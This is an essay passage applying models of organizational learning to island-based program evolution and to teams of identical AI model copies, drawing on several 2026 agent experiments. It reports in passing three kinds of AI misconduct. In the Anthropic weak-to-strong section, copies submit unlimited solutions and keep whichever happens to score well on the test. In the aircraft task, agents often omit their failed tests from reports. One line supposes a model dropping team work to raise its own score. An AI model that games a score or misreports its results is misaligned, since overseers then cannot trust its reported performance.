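A low migration rate protects the islands' diversity less than one might expect. If a migrant is better than every program on its new island, and its descendants double in number each generation, two copies become 50 in less than five generations. They fill the island long before the next exchange carries them to the next island. One outstanding program's descendants could therefore take over all four islands by about generation 65. A longer interval between exchanges delays this and gives each island more time to improve its own programs.

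FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model to write the new programs. In FunSearch, islands exchange programs only through restarts. Every four hours, the system deletes all programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. After the first restart, all the programs descend from at most half of the original populations. The restarts move effort away from poor islands but also remove variety.

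AlphaEvolve's program database combines ideas from island models with a method that keeps good programs of several different kinds. Google DeepMind ran ablation tests, which remove one component at a time. Results got worse without the evolutionary search, but no test removed only the islands, so the tests don't show how much separating the populations contributes.

A newer system, *TIDE* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the contact between islands according to how similar their programs are. A language model writes the programs, which are heuristics, or fast methods for finding good but not necessarily perfect solutions to problems such as planning a route. To compare two programs, TIDE removes comments and variable names and represents each program's remaining structure as a tree. It then counts the parts it must insert, delete or rename to turn one tree into the other. If the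 trees have 40 and 50 parts and the conversion takes ten edits, their similarity is 1 - 10/50, or 0.8. The similarity of two islands is the average over all pairs of programs.

When progress stalls, TIDE uses one of two kinds of migration. If two islands are similar, it replaces the worst program on one with the best program from the other, since keeping them apart would mostly duplicate work. If they are very different, the language model describes the main idea behind one island's best program, and TIDE adds this description to the instructions for writing new programs on the other. That island can then use the idea without giving up its own design. This also reduces the risk Cattani and Kim describe of combining incompatible pieces of two solutions.

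In TIDE, an island that goes a long time without improving gets a hybrid of its own best program and the best program found anywhere. TIDE produced better heuristics than earlier systems on nine kinds of problem. It also adjusts the numbers in each program separately and favours the kinds of prompt that have worked best, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the islands.

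Derex and Boyd ran an experiment that resembles an island model more closely than Bernstein and colleagues' does, because the participants themselves moved between subgroups. They asked groups of six to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels of difficulty, according to the review *Collective minds*. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The split groups reached higher levels than the groups that worked together. On this task, at least, occasional exchanges were enough to combine what the separate pairs had learned.

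### The costs of keeping groups apart

Separate groups repeat each other's work. If 20 engineers each test one of 20 possible changes, chosen independently at random, they will cover about 13 changes on average, and the other seven tests will be repeats. A shared list of completed tests would prevent this without revealing anyone's working theory, in line with Shore and colleagues' advice.

Good results also take longer to spread. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the others had to wait at most two extra rounds to see a new route, provided its finder kept using it. In the ring of four islands, an excellent program from the first generation reaches the last island only after 60 generations. Whether such delays matter depends on what the group loses while it waits. An engineer may lose little by using an inferior test set-up for another month, but a factory that runs an inferior production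 line for that long loses a month of savings.

Someone must also choose how much contact people have, usually before anyone knows how rugged the problem is or how people will copy each other. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, final scores fell only gradually as the share of cross-group links rose above 10%, but were much lower when there were almost none. If the number of contacts per person is fixed, it therefore seems safer to have slightly too many cross-group links than too few. Giving everyone far more contacts is riskier, as the fully connected organization shows.

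The laboratory head could also adjust the amount of contact over time. She could keep two teams apart while both are still improving and bring them together when progress slows, which is close to what TIDE does with its islands. She would not need a fixed schedule, but she would have to follow each team's progress and decide how long a team may go without improving before she steps in. If she waits for every team to get stuck, the other teams may go months without the best solution, and if she steps in after every bad week, the teams will have little time to develop different approaches.

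## What do the models predict for copies of one AI model that share findings instantly?

Results spread among copies of one AI model without delay unless someone chooses to delay them. A team of copies that share everything instantly has an extreme value on nearly every setting in the models of organizational learning.

March wrote about people and firms, as did Lazer and Friedman, so applying their models to copies of an AI model is inference. Copies can also do several things that the simulated members in those models can't.

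### Where copies fall on the models' settings

| Setting | Value for copies that share everything | Consequence in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate (p) | Near 1 | Dissenting beliefs vanish after about one period |
| Network | Everyone sees everyone (average path length 1) | A good solution reaches all members in one round |
| How often members look | Every round | No one has time to search alone |
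| Copying errors | None, since a copy can download the exact program | Copying never produces a new solution |
| Starting beliefs | Similar | There is little variety to begin with |

The adoption rate, p, is the least certain of these entries. According to He and colleagues, language-model agents fall between simulated agents, whose rules a programmer writes, and people, who learn from experience. The agents' behaviour comes from a trained model responding to a prompt, so p probably depends on the prompt. An instruction to build on the best result so far should raise p towards 1, and an instruction to finish one's own experiment first should lower it.

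The last row differs from the models, whose members start with random beliefs or solutions. According to The Decoder, a team led by Liwei Jiang found that a single language model tends to repeat itself on open-ended tasks, and that models from different companies give surprisingly similar answers. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever attributed the similarity between models to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which all models learn from much the same data. He thought that differences begin to appear in later stages. When Patel asked what would be gained from making copies of Sutskever, he expected diminishing returns, "because you want people who think differently rather than the same".

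### One chance to save a minority finding

Suppose a team of copies is investigating why a computer keeps crashing. Most of the copies blame the software, and the shared notes list it as the cause, but a few copies have worked out that a chip is faulty. If the adoption rate is 1, these few switch to the explanation in the notes after one period. The right explanation can enter the notes, which represent the organizational code, only during that period.

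In Jo's one-question version of March's model, the team ends up right with probability q, the code-learning rate, whether one copy knew the answer or fifty did. The table gives the chance of ending up right when q is 0.5. The figures for one and two dissenters come from Jo's formulas, and those for five follow from the same rules.

| Members who start out right | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
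| 1 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

When adoption is slow, a second dissenter is useful because she may still hold the correct belief after the first has given it up. At p = 1, all the dissenters give it up at the same time, so a team of instant adopters would gain nothing from having several copies make the same discovery independently.

That conclusion depends partly on Jo's simplification that the code is as likely to learn from one dissenter as from many. Under March's own rule, a larger majority is more likely to change the code. If q = 0.5 and no better-informed member agrees with the code, one dissenter changes it 50% of the time and five change it 97% of the time, even if all five change their minds by the next period. March's rule fits a team in which each report gives someone another chance to notice the finding. Jo's rule is closer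 to a team in which one copy summarizes the forum and may overlook a topic no matter how many colleagues have posted about it.

If q is 1, the team in the one-question model loses nothing, however fast its members adopt each other's findings. So instant adoption does no harm as long as the team records a minority finding before its holder drops it. This is easy for copies, since a program can log each copy's result before that copy reads any others.

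But the code in March's model holds only one belief per question, so it discards the old belief when it takes up a new one. In his 30-question version, a fast-learning code makes matters worse when members adopt its beliefs quickly, because the code takes up mistakes along with truths. A log, by contrast, can keep both explanations of the crash, with the evidence for each, until someone tests them. Leaving a question open in the notes is also safer than entering a conclusion early, because March's members keep their own beliefs wherever the code has none.

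Slower adoption would not help copies that all make the same mistake, just as it did not help the members in March's model when Chanda and colleagues gave them more false beliefs than true ones. If training has led every copy to blame software for crashes, copies that are kept apart will each make that mistake separately. Unlike March's members, though, the copies can test their belief by swapping the chip and seeing whether the computer still crashes.

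Newcomers are also less useful to a team of copies, because in March's model they help by being different. A fresh copy that hasn't read the team's notes may well disagree with them, but it has the same leanings the other copies had when they started. It can bring back an early idea that the team dropped too soon, but it has no new ideas beyond what random sampling adds.

### One hill and many duplicate trials

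Lazer and Friedman's full network starts with 100 solutions and loses nearly all of them in the first round, as its members adopt the best one. Copies that all start from the same solution have no variety to lose, but they also miss the head start of choosing the best of 100. When a solution consists of 20 choices, a random one scores about 0.50 on average before any rescaling, while the best of 100 scores about 0.66. Identical copies start from the equivalent of one random solution and climb whichever hill it is on.

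The network should therefore matter less to identical copies than it did to Lazer and Friedman's agents, and the starting points should matter more. If all the copies start at the foot of one hill, a line network would only slow their climb, unless random early choices led them to different hills. But agents that change one choice at a time and keep only improvements can't stray far from each other at first.

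On a single hill, adding copies soon brings little benefit. If n copies each try one of 20 possible changes, chosen at random, the expected number of different changes they test is

20 × [1 - (19/20)^n].

| Copies | Different changes tested, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 19.9 |
| 200 | 20.0 |

After the first 20 copies, the next 80 add only seven to the number of changes tested, and the next 100 add about 0.1 on average. These figures assume that each copy is equally likely to choose any of the 20 changes. If each copy instead chooses one of the same two favourites 90% of the time, and one of the other 18 the rest of the time, 100 copies test only about ten different changes.

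Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the same point about research in general. A second copy of a result adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first. The speedup from adding researchers therefore depends on how far the work can be divided into different useful tasks and recombined.

Duplicate trials are useful when measurements are noisy, because they show whether the first result was luck. A repeat would have shown this to the doctors who gave up on a better treatment too early. When scores are exact, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, a repeat adds no information.

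### When only the best result counts

The 1991 article contains a second model, in which organizations compete for first place. Each organization's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve. One organization faces N rivals whose distributions all have the same average and spread. If its own distribution matches theirs, its chance of coming first is 1/(N + 1). March varied this organization's average and spread to see when its chance rises above that.

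With one rival, a higher average always helps, and the spread doesn't affect who is the favourite. As the number of rivals grows, the spread matters more, until in the limit the average is irrelevant. The table shows this for three organizations facing rivals with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.

| Organization | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 1 rival | Chance of beating all of 99 rivals |
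|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its rivals | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| Better and steadier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.06% |
| Worse and more erratic | -0.5 | 2 | 41% | 7% |

The steady organization does better than the erratic one in most years, but it almost never beats all 99 rivals. The best rival typically scores about 2.5, and to match that the steady organization needs a result four standard deviations above its own average. The erratic one needs a result 1.5 standard deviations above its average, which happens about one time in 15.

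March thought that knowledge and good coordination usually make performance more reliable. Several independent projects may therefore be more likely to produce a winner than one coordinated effort, even if their average result is worse. But he noted that learning can also raise both the average and the spread of results, for example when a firm adopts a new technology that is clearly better but that nobody has mastered yet.

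The same reasoning applies within one team if only its best result will be used. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution is symmetric, so the expected highest draw is half that distance, or about 2.5, above the mean.

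Now suppose that the attempts are correlated at 0.9, because copies tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Each attempt can then be written as

√0.9 × (a draw that all copies share) + √0.1 × (the copy's own draw).

The shared draw is the same for every copy, so choosing among the copies can't improve it. Only the copies' own draws differ, and the best of these contributes √0.1 × 2.5, or about 0.8.

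| Attempts | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 | Correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

If copies' attempts have a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 is expected to be slightly worse than the best of three independent attempts. A strong model can make up for this with a higher average, which would need to be about 1.7 standard deviations higher for 100 such copies to match the best of 100 independent workers.

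The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, and some measurements seem to contradict it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, put the dependence between one model's repeated attempts at the same problem near zero. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of attempts at competition mathematics, reports an average correlation of -0.12. But the negative figure is an artefact of the formula, which gives -1/(N - 1) for any mix of right and wrong answers among N attempts at one problem. That is -0.25 for five attempts and -0.14 for eight.

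The near-zero figure is expected when a model answers the same prompt many times, because each answer is a separate random draw. The model's attempts may still be less varied than those of different people. Suppose two models each get 10% of their attempts right over ten problems. The first has a 10% chance of solving any of the problems on each attempt, while the second always solves the same one and never solves the other nine. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model will almost certainly solve all ten, and the second will still solve only one. For both models, attempts at a given problem are independent once the model's success rate on it is known. The correlation of 0.9 instead measures how far success depends on what all the copies have in common.

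Bay and Yearick calculate how much this common part limits what one can learn from averaging. If attempts correlate at ρ, n attempts estimate the model's success rate as precisely as n/(1 + (n - 1)ρ) independent attempts would. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred attempts are as precise as about nine independent ones, and no number of attempts is more precise than ten independent ones. This limit doesn't apply to searching for a single good answer, because the chance that at least one attempt is right keeps rising with the number of attempts, provided the model can solve the problem at all.

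A team benefits from that rising chance only if it can recognize the right answer, for instance by running a program against a complete set of tests. Otherwise it has to choose among the answers another way, perhaps by vote. Bay and Yearick point out that a vote among many attempts settles on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts only make the team more likely to choose it.

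Copying the most common solution among one's contacts may not prevent premature convergence in copies of one AI model. It worked for Barkoczi and Galesic's agents because they started with different solutions and had to search alone until agreement emerged. Copies may agree from the first round on whatever the model favours, in which case waiting for agreement would not delay convergence.

### What copies can do that the simulated members cannot

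The argument so far assumes that copies follow the same rules as the agents in these models, but they probably don't have to. Lazer and Friedman's agents copy any better solution they see. A language model can read that another copy reached a higher score, note how, and continue with its own approach. If copies did this reliably, a fully connected network would no longer imply a high adoption rate. Every copy would have the information, and the group would still hold many solutions.

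Whether copies converge or keep exploring depends on their instructions. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, a 2026 analysis of 10,000 experiments, agents that shared a leaderboard converged on one leading component, then spread out again because their prompts reserved some effort for variety. The effect of shared knowledge may also depend on why a group has converged. In *When Context Hurts* (2026), passing on knowledge helped agents explore when the convergence came from the model's training, but sometimes hurt when it came from the prompt.

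Copies can also change many choices at once. A solution with 20 yes-or-no choices has 20 variants that differ by one choice and 190 that differ by two. Working from a list, 210 copies could test all of these in one round, whereas 210 copies that each changed one choice at random would keep repeating the same 20 tests. On the production line, a copy that understood why small batches need quick-reset machines and versatile workers could propose all three changes together, without passing through the set-ups that score 45 and 40. Random large jumps rarely succeed, so this advantage depends on how well the copies understand the problem.

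Such a list also requires an agreement about who tests what. People can make such an agreement too, but a copy probably won't refuse to work on the least promising approach, as a scientist might if it took two years. Sutskever suggested in his interview with Patel that agents may even divide up the work without an agreement. An agent that sees all the others taking one approach may decide to pursue another, in which case sharing would increase the variety of approaches.

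Leaving a crowded approach spreads identical copies out only if they don't all decide at the same moment. Copies that see the same forum and reason in the same way may all switch to the same alternative. Random sampling will lead some of them to choose differently. A surer method is to have them claim approaches one after another, or to number the copies and give copy 7 the seventh item on a list of approaches.

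Convergence is also easier to reverse in software. In March's model, a correct belief that everyone has dropped cannot be recovered. The operator of a team of copies can save each copy's context and files before that copy reads the others' findings, and later restart the copy from that point. In the three-agent example, agent B saw A's solution and gave up its own, which was one step from the best one. If B could return to that solution and search without looking at A, it would have an 87% chance of finding the best one within five rounds. To do this, the operator would have to suspect that the team had missed something, and pay for the extra computation.

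Finally, unlike the members of March's organization, copies have no obvious private reason to adopt shared findings quickly. An operator can set how quickly each copy adopts them, for example by telling ten copies to ignore the shared notes for a week while 90 use them. This assumes that the copies work for the team's result. A model rewarded in training for its own score on each task might still drop a slow line of work for one that already scores well.

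All of these escapes require someone to arrange them or the AI model to choose them unprompted. The models of organizational learning still usefully describe what to expect when neither happens and a copy is just given the best result so far and told to improve on it.

### The case for large gains from shared learning

Some people expect instant sharing to be one of the greatest strengths of AI workers. In the January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines companies run entirely by AI systems as capable as people. A central model would create specialized copies of itself, send them to work throughout the company, and then absorb what each had learned. Human firms lose much of what their employees know because it takes years to teach, and a chief executive sees only filtered reports. Copies could pass on everything, including tacit knowledge, with almost no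 misunderstanding.

Patel also draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that societies innovate more when they connect more minds and ideas move more freely between them. A firm with millions of copies that share ideas perfectly would do extremely well on both counts. Patel gave only a 25% chance that he had roughly described how such firms will work.

Patel's central model takes in every copy's findings, which in March's terms is a code-learning rate of 1, and then sends out new copies that all hold the result, which is an adoption rate of 1. In the one-question model, such an organization loses nothing. In the 30-question model, it would also take up mistakes. Which result applies depends on whether the central model can tell a correct minority finding from a mistaken one. Patel assumes that every piece of knowledge gets "due consideration", which is the hard part to achieve.

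Much of the expected gain, however, doesn't depend on settling disagreements. A copy that repairs machines and a copy that answers customers learn about different things. When they pool what they know, neither has to give up a belief, just as March's members keep theirs on questions where the code records no belief. Fast sharing is then better, and the different jobs supply the variety. The models predict trouble when many copies work on the same problem and hold competing answers to it, as in a research team or a company choosing its strategy. The strategy example is awkward for Patel, who sees it as an advantage that a large firm could follow the thinking of a single mind.

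His essay does leave room for variety, suggesting that a firm might let departments compete for money and computing power. He also expects markets to correct companies whose internal plans no longer match what their customers want. In a note, he suggests that copies might do better to communicate in discrete tokens than in the model's raw internal states, because having to compress a finding forces the sender to work out what matters. A compressed message would also leave the recipient to fill in some details, and imperfect copying of that kind helped the agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulations.

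### Predictions that experiments could refute

The models give fairly definite predictions for several copies working on one problem with an accurate score, though each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

1. On a rugged problem with varied starting solutions, copies that see all results in every round will lead at first and end with worse solutions than copies that compare results only at intervals. On a smooth problem, both groups will end equally well. If constant sharing also wins on rugged problems, and the experiment runs long enough for slower groups to catch up, the copies aren't following Lazer and Friedman's rules.

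2. If all copies start alike, giving them different starting points will improve the final result more than reducing their contact will. The opposite result would suggest that random sampling alone produces enough variety for a slow network to protect.

3. As a team grows, its best result will soon stop improving if the copies choose their own experiments, and will go on improving for longer if someone assigns them different ones. If a hundred copies left to themselves cover as much ground as a hundred with assignments, copies are better at dividing work than the calculation of duplicate trials assumes.

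4. Copies that share measurements and failed attempts will keep a wider range of approaches than copies that share the leading solution. This prediction fails if a list of failures narrows the search as much as a leaderboard does.

5. Telling copies to exhaust their own approach before adopting another will remove most of the harm from constant sharing. If they converge just as quickly with that instruction, or without any contact at all, then the cause is what the copies have in common from the start, and changing how they communicate won't do much about it.

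## How do groups of language-model agents behave on the same search tasks?

In July 2026, He and colleagues had groups of 16 language-model agents play Wildcat Wells, the map game in which Mason and Watts's human groups earned more in efficient networks. The agents also earned slightly more in efficient networks, but only when they were instructed to pick their first spot at random. Without that instruction, nearly all started in the same place, and the network made no measurable difference to their earnings.

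### Sixteen agents on eight networks

Each agent was a separate instance of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Each map was a grid of 101 by 101 cells, with one best cell worth 100 points. He and colleagues made 60 maps, 20 at each of three levels of ruggedness. All the maps had one main peak and random bumps, the second level added three lower peaks, and the third added eight. Each kind of player searched every map on each of Mason and Watts's eight networks, in which everyone has three contacts.

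In each of the 15 rounds, an agent received a prompt with the rules, its own past choices and scores, and the full histories of its three contacts. The prompt stated that the agent was part of a network and that its only objective was to maximize its own total score. A second version of the agent received one more sentence in the first round, asking it to choose its first cell at random.

For comparison, two kinds of player used Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for searching with few trials. These players use the results they have seen to estimate every cell's score and the uncertainty of each estimate. They then choose a cell with a high estimate, or one uncertain enough that its score could be high. A fifth kind of player chose at random. Each of the five kinds played 480 games, for a total of 2,400. The human games used different maps, so only the players' behaviour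 and the direction of the network effect are comparable.

Each range in the table covers the three levels of ruggedness. The last column shows how much a group's average score over the whole game changes with each extra step of average path length.

| Players | Score in the last round | Games in which someone reached 99 points | Change per extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default agents | 84 to 91 | 25% to 54% | -0.41 |
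| Agents with a random first choice | 93 to 97 | 62% to 76% | -1.37 |
| Bayesian players | 97 to 100 | 91% to 99% | -0.99 and -1.26 |

The default agents picked the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of their 7,680 first choices. The centre is a reasonable starting point for a lone searcher, but 16 agents who all start there learn the value of one cell instead of 16. In the second round, each agent sees the same cell and score four times, once in its own history and three times in its contacts' histories. Random sampling is almost the only thing that can move the agents apart, and they spent the first several rounds spreading out.

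Asking the agents to make their first choice at random raised their average score over the whole game by 9.44 points. The choice of network mattered much less. Agents with random starts scored about 2.3 points higher on the most efficient network than on the least efficient one, and average scores varied by less than 3 points across networks for every kind of artificial player. The network's effect was reliable for the agents with random starts and for the Bayesian players. For the default agents, a slope as large as the one in the table would arise by chance more than half the time.

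He and colleagues found no sign that the effect of path length differed across the three levels of ruggedness for any of the players.

### Copying that ignores the score

He and colleagues counted a move as copying if it landed within three cells of a contact's previous choice. Agents with random starts copied in 86% of moves, default agents in 77%, and people in 54%. In the last round, the agents in a group were 2 to 3 cells apart on average, compared with 10 for people.

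The Bayesian players copied about as often (74% to 75%) as the default agents and ended up just as close together, so frequent copying can't explain the default agents' low scores. The difference seems to be in what they copied. The correlation between how often an individual copied and how much it earned was 0.87 to 0.90 for the Bayesian players, 0.69 for people, 0.42 for the agents with random starts and 0.25 for the default agents. Squaring these correlations shows that copying is associated with at least three-quarters of the variation in earnings among the Bayesian players and about 6% among the default agents.

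An extreme case shows why copying without regard to the score is worse than copying the best solution. Suppose 16 players hold solutions whose scores lie at random between 0 and 100. If everyone copies the best solution they can see, the group ends up with the highest of the 16 scores, which is about 94 on average. If players instead occasionally copy a randomly chosen contact, the group also ends up with a single solution, because a solution that nobody holds can't come back. But when everyone has the same number of contacts, each of the 16 solutions is equally likely to be the last one left, so the final score averages 50, the same as before any copying.

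The language-model agents fall between these two rules, since their scores rose during the game. The correlations may also exaggerate the contrast. Players who stay at the top of a peak next to their contacts count as copying in every round, so copying is partly a result of success as well as a cause of it.

### What fifteen rounds can test

The result fits the prediction that the network matters little to copies that all start alike, and that different starting points help them more than a different pattern of contact. It also shows that random sampling does not always supply enough variety by itself. The experiment only partly tests the prediction, because every agent had three contacts in every network and none worked alone or in a separate subgroup.

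These results don't support the prediction that slow networks find better solutions to rugged problems. As with the human games, 15 rounds may have been too few for slow networks to overtake fast ones. Herrmann and colleagues also found that the line network was behind in the short run on problems of intermediate difficulty.

A few more rounds would probably not have changed the outcome, because the agents had already gathered within 2 to 3 cells of each other and the slow networks had little variety left to preserve. In the last round, which is closer to what Lazer and Friedman measured, scores did not depend on path length for any of the artificial players, so the groups in slow networks had caught up with those in fast networks but not overtaken them.

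The networks and maps are a more serious obstacle. Even the slowest of the eight networks spreads information far faster than the line does, so most of the group learns of a good cell within a few rounds. The agents with random starts also finished with 93 to 97 points out of 100, so a better network could have improved their scores only slightly. A fair test would need much slower networks and harder maps as well as longer games.

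He and colleagues tested one model with one prompt and a medium setting for how long it reasons before answering. The rush to the centre may not carry over to other tasks. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 instances of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same eight networks, where pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same letter. In 2,000 trial prompts without any history, the model spread its choices almost evenly over the ten letters. The list of letters was shuffled, so it had no obvious first choice like the middle of a grid.

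With varied starting choices, groups in networks with longer paths and more clustering ended the game with more rival letters still in use. This agrees with the first half of Lazer and Friedman's argument, that slow networks preserve variety. The second half, that variety leads to better solutions, can't apply to this game because no letter is better than another.

### Inventing by combination

An older experiment on invention shows that it matters a great deal whether agents copy each other at all. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024), six instances of GPT-3.5 played Little Alchemy 2, a computer game in which players combine items to make new ones (fire and water make steam). Some items require ingredients from two separate chains of inventions. If the whole group follows the first promising chain, nobody develops the other.

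In one arrangement, all six agents saw each other's successful and failed combinations. In the other, they worked in three pairs, and agents occasionally visited another pair for 50 steps. The two arrangements did equally well when the agents decided for themselves how to use the information. Agents were slow to make the items their contacts had discovered, and slowest in the fully connected group, where they had more to read. Nisioti and colleagues then changed the program to add every new item directly to the inventories of the discoverer's contacts. With this perfect copying, the pairs with visits did better than the fully connected group.

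The network thus mattered only once the adoption rate was high, as Lazer and Friedman's model would suggest. But on its own, GPT-3.5 did no better than an agent choosing combinations at random. The agents in the study by He and colleagues, which used a later model and an easier task, followed their contacts in most moves without any such change to the program.

What agents share may matter more than who sees whom. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) used the same game with groups of ten, mostly simulated players that follow fixed rules. They had a language model write and improve programs that determine what to send to whom, based on what every player knows. The best programs led to 33% more discoveries on average than the best of five standard arrangements, which included working alone, fixed pairs, visiting pairs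 and a random network.

Colas and colleagues then kept each program's schedule of who sent how much to whom, but replaced the content with randomly chosen memories. Under the most successful programs, groups made 67 discoveries instead of 88, about as many as players made without sharing. Several of these programs sent players only what they could use. One passed on a failed combination only to players who held both ingredients and might have tried it. Others divided the players into subgroups that shared internally early in the game and with other subgroups later, much like an island model.

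The programs also helped by 16% when the players were instances of Gemini 3.0 Flash. The programs need access to all of each player's information. The operator of a team of copies has this access, but the head of a laboratory usually doesn't.

### Good choices and a narrow search

Agents still have this problem when they pay attention to the score. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave groups of ten agents 25 options with different average payoffs and noisy results. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could look at one other agent's latest choice and payoff before choosing. Each agent worked for its own reward. The researchers compared these groups with groups of the same model whose members could not see one another's choices or payoffs.

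When agents running gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of He and colleagues' model, copied an option, 93% of the time it was better than the best one they had found themselves. Yet the groups soon tried far fewer options and earned 21% less total reward than agents working alone. Agents running two other models earned 1.5% and 4% more when they could see other agents' work. With equal amounts of computing, none of these differences was statistically reliable after correction for testing three models, so the experiment is stronger evidence that seeing others' work didn't help than that it did harm.

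A simple statistical rule with no language model earned more when it could look at others, so the information itself was useful. In a random 15% of cases, Jha and colleagues also forced agents to choose without looking and to pick something they had neither tried nor seen. This made the gpt-oss-20b groups search more widely, but agents that could look still did not reliably beat agents that couldn't.

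In a second experiment, groups of five agents spent 49 rounds writing and revising instructions for themselves. In groups with contact, agents could also copy and revise each other's instructions. At the end, the five sets of instructions in a gpt-oss-120b group with contact descended, on average, from one of the group's first revisions, compared with 4.83 in a group without contact. Accuracy for the same amount of computing was about the same with and without contact, so the loss of variety did no measurable harm.

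The timing of contact did matter for another model, GLM-5.3-Flash. When each agent had to look at a colleague's work exactly four times, groups that spread these looks over the whole run finished 2.4 percentage points higher than groups that used them all in the first ten rounds. Agents that looked early more often copied the starting file, because their colleagues had not yet improved it. The difference for gpt-oss-120b was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

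### Exchanging solutions and exchanging test results

If identical copies have little variety to lose, reading each other's work should harm their results less than it harms a mixed team's. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, found this pattern on optimization tasks with automatic scoring, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under three procedures in which agents read each other's complete solutions, teams of copies of one model scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the same agents working independently, on a scale from 0 to 1, while mixed teams scored 0.02 to 0.08 lower. The mixed teams' members had proposed different kinds of solution, and a single exchange made their proposals much more alike.

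The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixed teams, because their own independent work set a higher standard for them, and most conditions had only five runs. Still, it suggests that an operator who uses several models for variety should collect their proposals before letting them read each other's. Similarly, in a study of research proposals, Chen and colleagues found that groups whose agents wrote down ideas before seeing anyone else's began with more variety than groups in ordinary discussion.

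More contact can help when agents exchange test results instead of solutions. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, studied groups of 40 agents looking for a hidden combination of settings. An agent that learns that one setting is wrong can discard every candidate that contains it, but each surviving candidate branches into two more detailed ones every round. If each contact's result rules out a tenth of an agent's remaining wrong candidates, their number is multiplied by 2 × 0.9^d per round, where d is the number of contacts. With six contacts the factor is 1.06 and the number of wrong candidates grows, while with seven it is 0.96 and they gradually disappear.

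In one task, based on software that keeps aircraft from colliding, the theory predicted a threshold of about 11 contacts. Four language models needed between 10 and 13 when the program shared every result automatically. When the agents chose what to report, they needed between 13 and 29, because they often did not report failed tests.

Zheng and colleagues also varied how long one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, reasoned before acting. With more reasoning, individual agents were at least as likely to find the answer, but they converged on the same tests, which looked informative. In the aircraft task, they tested 11.3 different settings out of 46, down from 25.5, and the group usually needed more contacts to eliminate its wrong candidates. A more capable agent won't necessarily be better at choosing something its copies haven't already chosen.

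## Do copies of one model converge on the same research ideas?

In 2026, several groups of researchers recorded which ideas identical agents tried on open research problems, and they mostly found that the agents concentrated on a few. In Wildcat Wells, nearly all of the sixteen agents began searching at the map's obvious starting point. A research problem has no such point, so copies that were free to choose their own methods might have spread out more.

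Copies of one model can crowd onto the same idea because they share a prior. Their common training and instructions may make that idea look best to each copy before it has seen any other copy's work. Copies may also imitate, dropping their own idea because another copy's scored higher. Giving them different starting points should help against a shared prior, and reducing contact between them should help against imitation. A group's ideas can also narrow for a good reason, when each copy's own experiments show that one method works best.

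### Nine copies and a weak teacher

Anthropic gave its nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model must learn a task from a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. Wen and colleagues chose it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the strong model learned to judge which of two chat replies is better.

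The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score - teacher's score) / (score with correct labels - teacher's score).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, for a PGR of 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each copy received a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to begin. According to Anthropic, one suggestion was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example gets.

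The 0.97 somewhat overstates how well the copies did, because they could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on that test. Their best method still scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried one of the copies' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

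The team without suggestions scored a little under 0.69, almost three times as high as the humans. It had the same kind of forum and code store as the team with suggestions, so comparing the two tests their starting points and can't show whether sharing helped or hurt. With only one team of each kind, the difference could be luck. If it wasn't, the suggestions may have helped because they came from people who knew the field, rather than because they were different.

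### Measuring the variety of ideas

Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, including self-training (in which a model learns from labels it produced itself), data filtering, ensembles and a category for everything else. At each step they calculated the idea entropy of the copies still at work,

H = -Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of copies whose current idea belongs to a given family, and the sum runs over all families in use. The table shows what nine copies can score.

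| How the nine ideas are spread | Idea entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| All in one family | 0 |
| Eight in one family, one in another | 0.50 |
| Five, two and two | 1.44 |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 |
| Nine different families | 3.17 |

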